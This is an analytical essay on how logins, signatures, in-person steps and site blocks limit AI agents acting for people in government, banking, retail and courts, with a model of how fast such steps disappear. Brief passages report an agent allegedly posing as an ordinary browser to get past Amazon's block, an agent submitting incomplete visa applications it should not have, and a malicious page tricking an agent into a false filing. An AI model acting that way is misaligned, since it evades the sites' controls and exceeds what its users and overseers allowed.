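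Some statistical and open-data offices have gone further by setting up servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. The US Census Bureau and France's open-data portal each have one. An agent can ask such a server for a county's population and get a table back, which is more reliable than reading the number off a web page. But these servers provide public data, not the user's own tax file, and they can't submit forms, so most of the friction in claiming a benefit or registering a company remains. A server that could submit forms would also need to establish whose form it was submitting.

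### America.gov and Login.gov

The United States is the clearest current case of a government moving from providing information to handling transactions. America.gov opened on 29 September 2026 as a chatbot that answers questions using more than 29,000 official sources, with no account needed. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it can guide people through an application but can't file one. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports the site's promise that users will be able "to complete forms, applications, renewals all in one place" by early 2027.

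On the day of the launch, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov". Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026) describes it section by section. The order calls the site "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government" and has it authenticate users through Login.gov, the government's existing sign-on service. It covers services with more than 100,000 users a year but excludes the military, the intelligence agencies and tax filing with the IRS. It also says it will not create a central system of records on Americans. Bureaucracy Times points out that one login could still open records at many agencies, and that the order doesn't cover what logs Login.gov keeps.

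A month earlier, the White House budget office had set deadlines for the login in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026). Agencies have until the end of August 2027 to offer Login.gov on the websites of the most heavily used services, and another year for the rest. An agency that can't comply must send a notice personally certified by its head, with a copy to Congress. That is at least embarrassing, whereas Germany's Online Access Act had no penalty for a missed deadline. The US requirement also asks much less of agencies than the German law did, since adding a login is easier than rebuilding a service.

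The memo would reduce repeated identity checks. Agencies should accept a check that Login.gov has already done at the required level, and should fill in forms from a person's Login.gov account if she agrees. They must also avoid friction that a service's risks don't justify, and track how many people fail the identity check or give up. If agencies comply, someone whose agent deals with ten federal services might have to prove her identity only once.

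But the mandate doesn't apply to websites used solely by organisations or by individuals acting for someone else. If people acting for themselves also use the service, the agency must offer them Login.gov but can decide whether to offer it to representatives. Vought encourages agencies to go further but sets no deadline. The United States is therefore requiring agencies to let logged-in people transact online for themselves, while leaving it optional to recognise anyone they delegate to.

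### The first passport applications

Passports are the first real test of the new arrangement. Americans applying for a first passport have had to visit a post office, library or other acceptance facility to take an oath before an official. IANS's *First US passport to go fully online* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, at the launch of America.gov, promised an online application from 2027 with "no appointment, no line". FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026) reports that by early November an official at the White House design team behind the site expected applications to start earlier, in December, and the "vast majority of Americans" to be able to apply online by the end of 2027.

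The State Department then announced an even earlier start for its pilot, which was due to begin on 16 November and run until 20 November 2027 (Sanchez, 2026, *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*). *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants* (Dille, 2026) confirms that people reach it through America.gov. The pilot is open only to adults in the United States who have a certificate of naturalisation, or who once had a passport but don't qualify for an ordinary renewal. People born in the United States who have never had a passport must wait for a later phase, when the department plans to accept birth certificates.

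| Step | Before | In the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right form | Search the State Department's website | Answer questions on America.gov |
| Prove identity | Show documents to an official | Submit an identity document and pass a face scan through Login.gov |
| Take the oath | In person | Record a video, under penalty of perjury |
| Pay | $130, plus $35 for the acceptance facility | $130, plus $35 for reviewing the video and the identity evidence |
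| Decision | A passport officer | A passport officer, who also watches the video |

The pilot saves applicants a trip and an appointment, which may take half a day for someone who lives far from a post office. But it removes very little of what stops an agent from applying on someone's behalf. The face scan is meant to confirm that a living person is present and not a program, and according to Sanchez, the department warns that nobody may sign or submit an application for someone else. An agent can gather the documents and explain the questions, but the applicant has to do the rest herself, which probably takes a few minutes every ten years.

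The department still charges the $35 fee, even though it no longer requires a visit, because a person has to watch the video. Moving a step online doesn't end the institution's own work unless the institution also changes how it makes decisions.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services*, Congress directed the State Department, in its authorisation act for 2025, to open online applications to most people, including first-time adults, and to use more tools in deciding renewals while keeping human officers. The department also plans six new passport offices, the last due to open in winter 2028, which suggests it expects many people to keep coming in person.

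Online passport renewal has expanded more slowly. It began as a limited release in 2022, and in 2026 the State Department was still only proposing to extend it to people abroad and those whose passports had more than a year left. The new pilot's early start is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the pilot will grow.

Critics of America.gov doubt that a better way to reach government services is enough. Several public-sector technologists told FedScoop at the launch that the chatbot did not yet make services easier to use. Former government technology leaders want changes to the systems that decide who is eligible for federal and state benefits and enrol them (Robles, 2026, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov*). Their argument is strong for benefits, because a chatbot that collects a form faster doesn't shorten the benefits office's checks. The design team accepts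 that it doesn't control those offices. FedScoop reports that the team's information chief described America.gov to an interviewer as a "doorway" to systems that each department runs.

Two documents would show whether the government intends to open its services further to AI agents. The budget office must issue instructions for carrying out the executive order by the end of December, and could use them to tell agencies whether to accept software that acts for a person. The agency that runs Login.gov must send the budget office a report by the end of February on digital credentials that people could reuse across services.

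### Australia, Britain and the European Union

In September 2026, Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, told a conference that people would eventually ask a personal agent to fill out their tax return, and that it would deal with the government's own agents. But Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) reports that he also thought public services were "a long way" from accepting such agents. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy head of the agency that pays most Australian benefits, named two obstacles. Agencies can't yet establish an agent's identity and whom it acts for, and nobody has settled who is responsible if a user sets up her agent badly.

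Thorpe expected to solve the identity problem, but neither official gave a date, so the article is evidence only of intention. It is still useful because officials who run the systems said publicly what was missing, and anyone can check next year whether they have built it. Thorpe thought agents that assist staff would be easier to introduce, so the Australian government may use agents itself well before it accepts agents acting for the public.

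Some governments are building their own assistants, but this doesn't open their services to agents that users choose themselves. The British government announced in 2025 that it would test agents to help people with tasks such as finding work, with a national launch possible from late 2027. In January 2026 Anthropic said it would help build the first of them for GOV.UK. Ukraine has also put its own assistant, Diia.AI, in its public services app. Such assistants can save people a lot of searching and typing, but an institution could use them as a reason to keep outside agents away.

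The European Union is working on identity first. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official credentials, such as proof of age or a driving licence. Its owner can share one fact without showing the whole document, and can sign documents with the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. Banks and some other private companies will have to accept the wallet about a year after that deadline, but nobody will have to use it.

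Wallets should make remote identity checks faster and more uniform, much as Estonia's card did. However, the law requires the owner to have sole control of the wallet and she must approve each request, so using one is still an online transaction by a logged-in person. An agent could prepare a tenancy application in Lisbon, but it would have to wait ten seconds while its user approved the identity check on her phone. A separate European Commission proposal for business wallets would let companies authorise representatives digitally, which is closer to what agents need. The proposal still has to become law, and someone would then have to decide whether software can be a representative.

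### How an agent can prove it has permission

The part that Thorpe found missing has a reasonably well-understood design. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* builds it from standards that websites already use for logins. Suppose a founder wants her agent to file her company's annual update at a registry that accepts such credentials. The process would work like this:

1. The founder logs in with an identity provider that the registry trusts. The provider issues a signed digital token that identifies her.
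2. The agent has a token of its own, which gives it a unique identity and can record who supplies it and what it is designed to do.
3. The founder approves a delegation token that links the other two. It limits the agent to one company and one type of filing, and expires at the end of the month.
4. The agent sends the filing to the registry with the tokens.
5. The registry checks the signatures, confirms that the founder hasn't withdrawn her permission and compares the filing with the limits. If everything matches, it accepts the filing and records which agent acted for whom.

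If the agent tried to change the company's directors, the registry would refuse because the delegation token doesn't cover that. But an agent that logs in with the founder's password can do whatever she can, and she can stop it only by changing the password, which locks out everything else that uses it.

Translating an instruction into limits is harder than checking a signature. The founder might tell her agent to "sort out the company paperwork", and some person or program has to turn that into a list of permitted filings. If the list is too short, the agent will keep asking questions, and if it is too long, the agent will have powers she never thought about. The design favours limits on particular records and actions, because software can enforce those exactly, and adds instructions in ordinary language to them.

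The credentials also don't show that the agent has understood its user or is telling the truth. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into filing a false address, and filing addresses is within its limits, the registry will receive a valid request. Narrow limits reduce the damage, and the log helps people work out afterwards what happened.

In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on how to identify software agents, control what they can access and record what they do, and asked for comments. It suggested adapting existing standards instead of inventing new ones. The paper concentrates on agents that work inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use. A citizen's agent dealing with a tax office is a harder case, because the office doesn't control the agent and may know nothing about the company that made it.

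Even a finished standard would leave each institution free to refuse the credentials, as the Social Security Administration already refuses powers of attorney.

### What payment networks let agents do

Payment companies have made the most progress on recognised delegation. Their systems differ in what the customer approves and what the seller or bank can check.

| System | What the customer approves | What the other side can check |
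|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | A particular agent's use of her card | That the payment token belongs to that agent |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Depends on the agent's own service | That a signed request comes from an agent Visa has approved |
| Agent Payments Protocol, from Google | An exact basket, or instructions with limits if she won't be there | That the purchase matches what she signed |
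| Stripe's shared payment tokens | A purchase through the agent | That the token is for this seller and within the permitted amount and time |

Visa's system is mainly for checking whether a visitor to a shop is a trustworthy agent or a bot to block, while the Agent Payments Protocol is mainly for checking whether the customer wanted the purchase. A shop may need both checks, so the systems are partly complementary. The difference matters most in a dispute. If an agent buys the wrong flight, a seller who can show a signed instruction matching the ticket's dates and price has a much better case than one who can show only that the agent was genuine.

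Actual use is hard to judge from announcements. Mastercard said that agents had completed purchases in nine Asia-Pacific markets in 2026, each a ride that the agent booked and paid for, but Vota describes these as pilots with a handful of transactions. They show that an agent can complete a delegated purchase from start to finish, but they don't yet show how common fraud or errors would be across millions of payments.

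Vota argues that public services should copy the principle by letting a citizen prove her identity once and give her agent a limited permission, which she could withdraw, to finish the application. He cites Kenya, where rules issued in 2010 let banks serve customers through outside agents, such as shopkeepers, that the central bank had approved. But those agents worked for the banks, which could check and dismiss them, whereas a tax office would have to accept agents that work for the taxpayer.

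Payments are also easier to open to agents than government services are. A network such as Mastercard can write one set of rules for thousands of banks, and a wrong purchase has a known price that somebody can refund. Government agencies operate under many different statutes. A false statement on a passport form is a crime, and a refund doesn't undo a benefit refused because of an agent's mistake. It would make sense for agencies to begin with requests that are easy to reverse, such as booking an appointment or ordering a copy of a record.

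### Blocked agents and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Many websites still block software. Vota sent a simple automated browser to a Kenyan health charity's website, and the server blocked it. When he had an AI agent check Mastercard's press release announcing its shopping agents, Mastercard's website blocked the agent too. Such security filters usually predate AI agents and were set up to stop spam and the mass copying of pages. An institution that wants to admit agents has to change its filter as well as its policy.

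Other refusals are deliberate, like those of the American banks that object to customers' agents. eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to forbid shopping agents it hasn't approved. The most important dispute is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its user.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet agent logged in to customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity got around a block Amazon had put in place. Perplexity replied that the agent acts on the customer's instructions and should have the same access as the customer. The dispute is over whose permission counts, because American law forbids accessing a computer "without authorization", and the customer had authorised Comet while Amazon had told it to stay out.

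An earlier case favours Amazon. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to use Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the members had agreed. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California took a similar view and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case was pending. The appeals court suspended that order about a week later while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer pause.

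If Amazon's argument prevails, any private service could refuse a user's agent even when the user has consented, and companies could set their own terms for agents, including fees. If Perplexity's argument prevails, agents could use ordinary logins almost everywhere, and institutions would have much less time to design proper ways for people to delegate tasks to them. The result would apply less directly to public agencies, which can't turn away an eligible person as a shop can. They can still require her to apply in a particular way, as the State Department does with passports.

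### Who gains from opening and who from staying closed

Whether a shop lets agents in depends heavily on how it makes money. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, mostly by showing products to shoppers. An agent ignores the advertisements. Suppose a smaller shop makes $5 in profit and $2 in advertising on each order. If customers use agents for 300 of those orders, the shop loses $600 in advertising and needs 120 extra orders to make up for it. A little-known shop that agents recommend might easily get them. A shop that most customers already visit has fewer new orders to win, so large retailers have more reason to keep outside agents away and offer assistants of their own.

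Banks face a similar choice about whether to admit agents. A small financial company such as Meow can attract customers by welcoming them, while an established bank that does so risks having its customers deal with another company's assistant instead of with the bank. Banks also have a good reason for caution that retailers lack, because they may have to refund a customer whose agent has sent her savings to a criminal.

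Payment networks and identity providers gain when institutions open to agents, as long as the agents have to use their credentials. The makers of approved agents gain too, and might not mind a long approval process that keeps smaller rivals out. Some firms that help people with paperwork would lose business. Rubio promised passport applicants that they would no longer need to pay a "middleman", and the market for form-filling help shrinks whether the government's chatbot or a personal agent fills in the forms.

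Public agencies rarely compete for customers, so they feel less pressure to open to AI agents. An agency saves money when an AI agent submits a complete application instead of a muddled one, or checks a claim's progress without phoning. Its costs rise when AI agents submit more applications than it can read. The agency pays those costs from its own budget, while the public gets most of the time savings, so a stretched office has good reason to wait. Vota expects people to avoid services that their agents can't complete, but people who need a passport have no alternative provider.

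Jordan and colleagues are more cautious than Vota, and accept that friction at login and payment may be useful. Delegation could give agencies a reason to remove some of it. An agent that has to present a credential tied to one verified person can't file anonymously, and an agency can count what it files. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for exposed services because it allows a limit per claimant. A German social court that accepted such credentials could let each claimant's agent file directly and still cap the number of pages.

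## How to estimate how long the brake will last

Institutions usually drop their requirements one at a time. To estimate how long the friction will last, we need to know how many steps still require a human and how quickly institutions drop such requirements.

### A simple model of removal

Suppose a procedure has k steps that only a human can complete, and institutions remove each one at a yearly rate h. At h = 0.15, a step still in place has about a 14% chance of disappearing within a year, and the average step lasts a little under seven years. If the steps disappear independently, the chance that an agent faces none of them after t years is:

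chance that all are gone = (1 − e^(−ht))^k

The part in brackets is the chance that one particular step has gone. At h = 0.15, that is 53% after five years. The chance that all three of three steps have gone is 0.53 cubed, or about 15%.

| Rate h | Average life of a step | All three steps gone after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 14 years | 3% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 6.7 years | 15% | 47% |
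| 0.25 | 4 years | 36% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 77% | 98% |

The simplest way to get a rough estimate of h from past cases is to divide the number of steps removed by the total years it took to remove them, counting from when a workable substitute existed. The American tax signature form took 16 years to remove, Estonia's in-person divorce application almost 23, New York's in-person notarisation rule about 11 and British open banking's 90-day login rule four. Four removals in 54 years give an h of about 0.07. Individually, the cases give rates from 0.04 to 0.25, so an h of 0.15 is somewhat optimistic and 0.5 is higher than any of them.

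Even 0.07 may be too high, because it counts only four steps that were all eventually removed. Estonian couples still have to meet an official to divorce, and Indians still enrol for Aadhaar in person. Including these two steps adds about 41 years without a removal and lowers the estimate to 0.04. But governments dropped some in-person steps within days in March 2020, which a constant rate can't represent. A range of 0.04 to 0.25 is a reasonable place to start, with some extra chance of a crisis that removes many steps at once.

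### Steps that disappear together or come back

The independence assumption fails when one law or identity system removes several steps at once. If a digital wallet replaced an identity check, a signature and a visit together, the three steps would behave like one, and the chance that all were gone after five years would be 53% instead of 15%. If each step still had a rate of 0.15 but only a third of that rate came from reforms that remove all three, the chance would be 27%.

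Dependence between steps can also slow their removal. An agency can't accept software as a representative until it can identify the software, and it may not drop a signature requirement until it has some other proof of consent. If three steps must be removed in a fixed order, each at a rate of 0.15 per year once the previous one is gone, the chance that all three are gone after five years is only 4%.

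Institutions also bring steps back or invent new ones, as Companies House did with its identity checks. If they remove steps at a rate of 0.15 a year and restore them at 0.05, the chance that all three are absent after ten years is 27%, compared with 47% if none are restored. That chance never rises above 42%.

### Why complete removal is often the wrong test

Removing the longest human step can lift most of the limit on an agent with a willing principal, even if the other steps last for decades. Suppose the three steps take the principal 60 minutes, 5 minutes and 5 minutes. If the institution removes only the first, her time per case falls from 70 minutes to 10, and she can handle seven times as many cases. At h = 0.15, the chance that the institution removes that step within five years is 53%.

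One remaining step is enough to stop an agent with no principal, so 15% is the relevant figure for such an agent. Even 15% is probably too high, because the step that ties an account to a real person is likely to be among the last to disappear.

### The argument for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the slow view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed economies. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them as separate processes. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve very fast, because adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change.

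Electricity is their main precedent. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had still done little for productivity. Factories gained much only after owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are serious. They and other researchers catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. But they think institutions should change. They warn that if governments adopt AI too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability. They also credit America's E-SIGN Act, which made electronic signatures legally valid, with speeding up digital commerce.

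Their later writing puts more weight on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) start their analysis from bottlenecks. If clinical trials take years, faster drug discovery alone won't deliver cures quickly, so people should also ask how to make trials faster. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical still. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they deny that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

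Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the slow view holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

The electricity comparison fits institutions better than it fits the people who deal with them. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity, but a person with a grievance can start using a chatbot right away. Self-represented lawsuits in American federal courts rose sharply within two years, although the courts themselves had hardly changed. Applicants can therefore adopt AI in months while institutions take years, and a backlog builds up in the meantime.

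### The argument for rapid change

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very fast progress which predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

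AI 2027's predictions have a mixed but improving record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. By November, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had not predicted until five months later.

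These dates are for capabilities. The group's clearest statement about institutions is in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk essay it wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor. The two sides agreed that AI would spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. Until then, industries would hand over tasks only as they came to trust the AI and built the interfaces and workflows it needed. They also agreed that if companies deployed strong AGI within the next decade, its effects would not be normal.

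The two camps disagree more about how long the period before strong AGI will last than about institutions during that period. In the essay, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The November forecast puts a similar threshold much closer, which could leave institutions a year or two to adapt. The forecasters recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would require institutions to move quickly.

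Some people who expect rapid change think AI could overpower institutions. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. An AI like that would not need a registrar's approval. The removal model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that institutions still control their own procedures.

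Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient without much more computing power or data. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more than 50% likely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

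Erdil described the feedback loop as the main difference between the two of them, so the later date is not evidence that banks or courts will hold AI back. The later date does, however, give institutions more time. In the model, the chance that three independent steps will all be gone by 2040 is 24% at h = 0.07 and 68% at h = 0.15.

### Three reasons to expect faster removal than in the past

The first is that AI can write the software institutions need, so an agency that wants a new portal waits less time for programmers. But coding was rarely the reason projects took decades. Narayanan points out that AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they deliver software only moderately faster. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October report of a study in which human review absorbed much of the gain from faster coding.

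Suppose an agency needs five years to open a service to agents and spends 30% of that time writing software. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project still takes 3.65 years, because the other 3.5 years of work are unchanged. That is a useful reduction, equivalent to raising h from 0.2 to 0.27.

AI can also reduce the work of reform for officials who already want it, for example by finding requirements to drop. According to the Cato Institute's *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*, San Francisco and a Stanford laboratory used AI to search nearly 16 million words of city law for obsolete reporting duties. They found 528 mandatory reports, and the city marked 140 for elimination. In Honolulu, a system that checks applications for mistakes helped cut the time to complete residential permits by 70%. The Cato Institute favours deregulation and presumably chose successful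 examples, but it acknowledges that adopting such tools is a political process.

The second reason is competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that organisations that replace people with AI will outcompete those that don't, so the pressure to remove humans grows even if nobody wants the overall result. Adoption can therefore spread even if slow institutions never change, because faster ones can replace them. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses the opposite prediction, from the trading firm Citadel Securities, that slow adoption inside institutions will prevent rapid displacement. "Schumpeterian" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms destroy old ones. A new firm can start with procedures designed for agents, so it skips the adoption process that takes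 an old firm years.

This argument is strong for shops and fairly strong for banks, whose customers can leave, but weak for a passport office. Competition can still affect public bodies indirectly. Two companies can agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a fast-growing business can force a change in the law. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, note that Uber and Airbnb succeeded partly by paying fines and growing until lawmakers had little choice but to legalise what they did.

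The third reason is probably the most important in the next few years. Agents can use websites built for people, so they don't have to wait for an institution to build an interface. The IRS had to build a system before people could file taxes electronically, but an agent that can fill in an existing form needs nothing new. In their 2025 essay, both camps said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. Agents have improved a great deal since then, as the OSWorld 2.0 results showed.

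According to AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic reported in October that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website when it shouldn't have. The website didn't prevent the submissions, but an incomplete application won't result in a visa, and a website that receives enough of them is likely to add a check. For writing and submission, the limit therefore depends mainly on how reliable agents become and whether websites block them. This doesn't affect identity checks or hearings.

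### What faster software does not speed up

Some requirements are set by law, and changing them takes votes or a court ruling. Curl and colleagues give the example of Upsolve, a non-profit that wanted trained volunteers to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits in New York. Only lawyers may give legal advice there. A federal judge ruled for Upsolve, but an appeals court set the ruling aside. The help was mostly explaining a form with boxes to tick, which current AI could do easily, but the same rules may apply to an AI tool.

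States can also move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to technology. Utah and Arizona both loosened their rules on who may provide legal services. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of organisations authorised under the new rules grew from 19 to 136 in Arizona. In Utah it fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the entry requirements, even though regulators there had received only 20 complaints in total.

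Law can also change quickly. The E-SIGN Act covered electronic signatures across a whole economy in one statute, and the pandemic orders took effect at once. A legislature could recognise agents just as quickly if a majority wanted to, but AI's ability to draft a bill in minutes does not create that majority.

Liability also takes time to settle, because courts usually decide who pays for a mistake only after someone has made one and somebody else has sued. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, faced lawsuits in 2011, 2017 and 2024 over whether it was practising law without a licence, and in 2015 it accepted conditions in North Carolina. A regulator can shorten the wait by writing clear rules in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite small drones, whose use grew rapidly after the American aviation regulator clarified the rules in 2016. A bank that doesn't know whether it must refund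 a customer for her agent's error has good reason to wait for similar clarification.

Coordination is hard because everyone has to wait for the slowest participant. If a service needs ten agencies to connect their databases, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. AI can write the connecting software for all of them, but each agency still has to agree on what a field such as "household income" means, decide who may see the data, and accept the blame for a leak.

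Another problem for courts is that people want human judges. Curl and colleagues cite the law professor Yonathan Arbel's prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Arbel also calculated that moving all of America's civil legal aid money, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by 30% at most. AI can help judges read faster, but Curl and colleagues think judges can only speed up so much without giving up real human judgement.

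### Estimates for four kinds of institution

The model can turn assumptions about h into dates. If institutions of one kind have the same k and h, half of them will have removed every step after:

years until half are open = −ln(1 − 0.5^(1/k)) / h

The estimates below cover routine requests that an agent makes in the United States, Britain and the European Union for someone who has already proved her identity. "Open" means the agent can finish the request within limits she has set, without her having to do anything for that request. The steps and the rates are the author's judgement.

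| Institution | Steps that must go | Assumed h | Years from December 2026 until half are open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private platforms, such as shops and booking sites | 1: the ban on outside agents | 0.15 to 0.5 | 1 to 5 |
| Banks, for payments from an existing account | 2: approval of each payment; unclear liability | 0.15 to 0.4 | 3 to 8 |
| Central agencies, such as tax and benefits offices | 3: personal login; personal signature; no status for software as a representative | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 to 16 |
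| Courts | 3: personal filing; sworn statement; hearing | 0.04 to 0.1 | 16 to 40 |

The rate for platforms is well above the historical range because a company can change its terms without a new law and may lose customers if it doesn't. Banks also compete, but they answer to regulators and may have to cover losses. Central agencies have moved quickly under mandates, though those mandates have usually covered people acting for themselves. The rate for courts is close to that of the slowest historical cases. Many courts will probably never drop the hearing, because its purpose is to let a judge question a person.

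The wait is much shorter for a principal who will spend ten minutes on each request. Some platforms and banks already require no more than that, and most banks probably will reach that point within three years. A reasonable estimate is that half of central agencies will get there in one to six years. Courts meet this standard only in part, because an agent can already prepare most of a filing for the principal to check and sign, but a hearing alone usually takes more than ten minutes.

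If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the lower end of each range becomes more likely for platforms, banks and agencies. Their customers would see the cost of every remaining human step much more clearly, and officials would have far better help with reform. The effect on courts would be smaller, since they require judges and witnesses to be present for reasons other than a lack of capable software. None of the ranges applies if AI takes control away from governments.

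For private platforms, the Amazon and Perplexity case could shift the range most. A final ruling for Perplexity would make the one-year end more likely, while a ruling for Amazon would make five years or longer more likely. If a big retailer admitted agents and visibly gained customers, that might shift the range as much as either ruling.

For banks, the main sign that the brake is easing would be a rule on who bears the loss when an authorised agent sends money to the wrong place. If regulators or payment networks set one by the end of 2027, three or four years becomes a realistic estimate of how long the brake will last. A large fraud carried out through customers' agents would prolong it, probably by years.

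For central agencies, the American budget office's instructions on America.gov, due this month, are an early test. If they tell agencies to accept software acting for a verified person, that would justify a higher h, because it would affect many services at once. Repeated delays to the next phase of online passports would justify a lower h, as would a trend of agencies responding to surges by requiring appointments.

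For courts, the range would shorten if several states let people resolve small claims in writing by default, or offered AI arbitration that both sides could freely choose. If more states followed Arizona, legal help from AI would be easier to get, but the hearing would remain. If courts respond to more filings mainly by charging fees and tightening entry rules, as Germany may, the brake could last more than 40 years.

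## How to decide which frictions to keep

Some requirements, such as court hearings, may last for decades because they serve a clear purpose. Others last only because nobody has removed them, though some of these happen to be useful. A long claim form, for example, can keep a court's workload manageable even if its designers only wanted the information. Before an institution simplifies a procedure for agents, or adds a fee because of them, it needs to know what each obstacle currently does.

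### What a requirement may be doing

| Function | Example | Have agents emptied it? | Cheaper replacement | Whom it harms if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationing capacity | A long claim form | Mostly, where writing was the obstacle | A limit per person | People with good claims and no agent |
| Screening out weak claims | A detailed written explanation | Mostly | Checks against existing records | People who explain themselves badly |
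| Proving identity | Showing a passport at a counter | No | One remote check that several offices accept | People without documents |
| Signalling effort | A tailored cover letter | Yes | A work sample or track record | People who write their own |
| Giving time to reconsider | The days it takes to prepare a lawsuit | Yes, unless the law sets a waiting period | A fixed waiting period | People who need to act quickly |
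| Requiring an official's consent | A judge's approval of a search warrant | No, if the official really decides | None that keeps the power to refuse | People waiting for a decision |

One appointment can serve several of these purposes. If an office drops the appointment because a face scan now proves identity, it may find that the appointment had also been limiting the number of requests.

The best evidence that AI has made a friction lose its function concerns the effort of writing job proposals. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price, which ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for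 tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any proposals and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The model covers one freelance market and assumes that written applications become useless, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

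Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that after a large platform introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied on work histories instead. Work histories may be a poor replacement, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. They also don't help newcomers, who have no work history. But an institution that still uses personal statements to find out who is serious now learns very little from them, while applicants who write their own still spend an evening doing so.

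### Why removing a small obstacle can have large effects

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks friction is bad by default, because paperwork and phone calls stop people from doing things they should do, but he also thinks some friction is "load bearing". He places activities on a scale with five levels: automatic, easy, legal but annoying, illegal, and impossible. When something moves from annoying to easy, people do far more of it, and he argues that this can also change the nature of the activity. His main example is American sports betting. Participation rose sharply once people could bet easily on their phones, and he would now keep betting legal but make people go somewhere to do it.

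A shop may be able to afford a refund policy only because few customers use it. Suppose it makes $20 on each of 10,000 orders and pays $50 to any customer who complains that a parcel was late. If 2% of customers bother to complain, the payments take $10,000 out of a $200,000 profit. If agents complain on behalf of half the customers, the payments come to $250,000 and the shop loses $50,000. It will probably end the policy, even for customers who complained honestly.

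Mowshowitz expects something similar with lawsuits. When suing is cheap, a threat to sue becomes believable, and people change their behaviour even if nobody files a suit. There are already some signs of exploitation at scale. The surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected include a few organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to entries on American voter rolls, which affect voters who made no request themselves.

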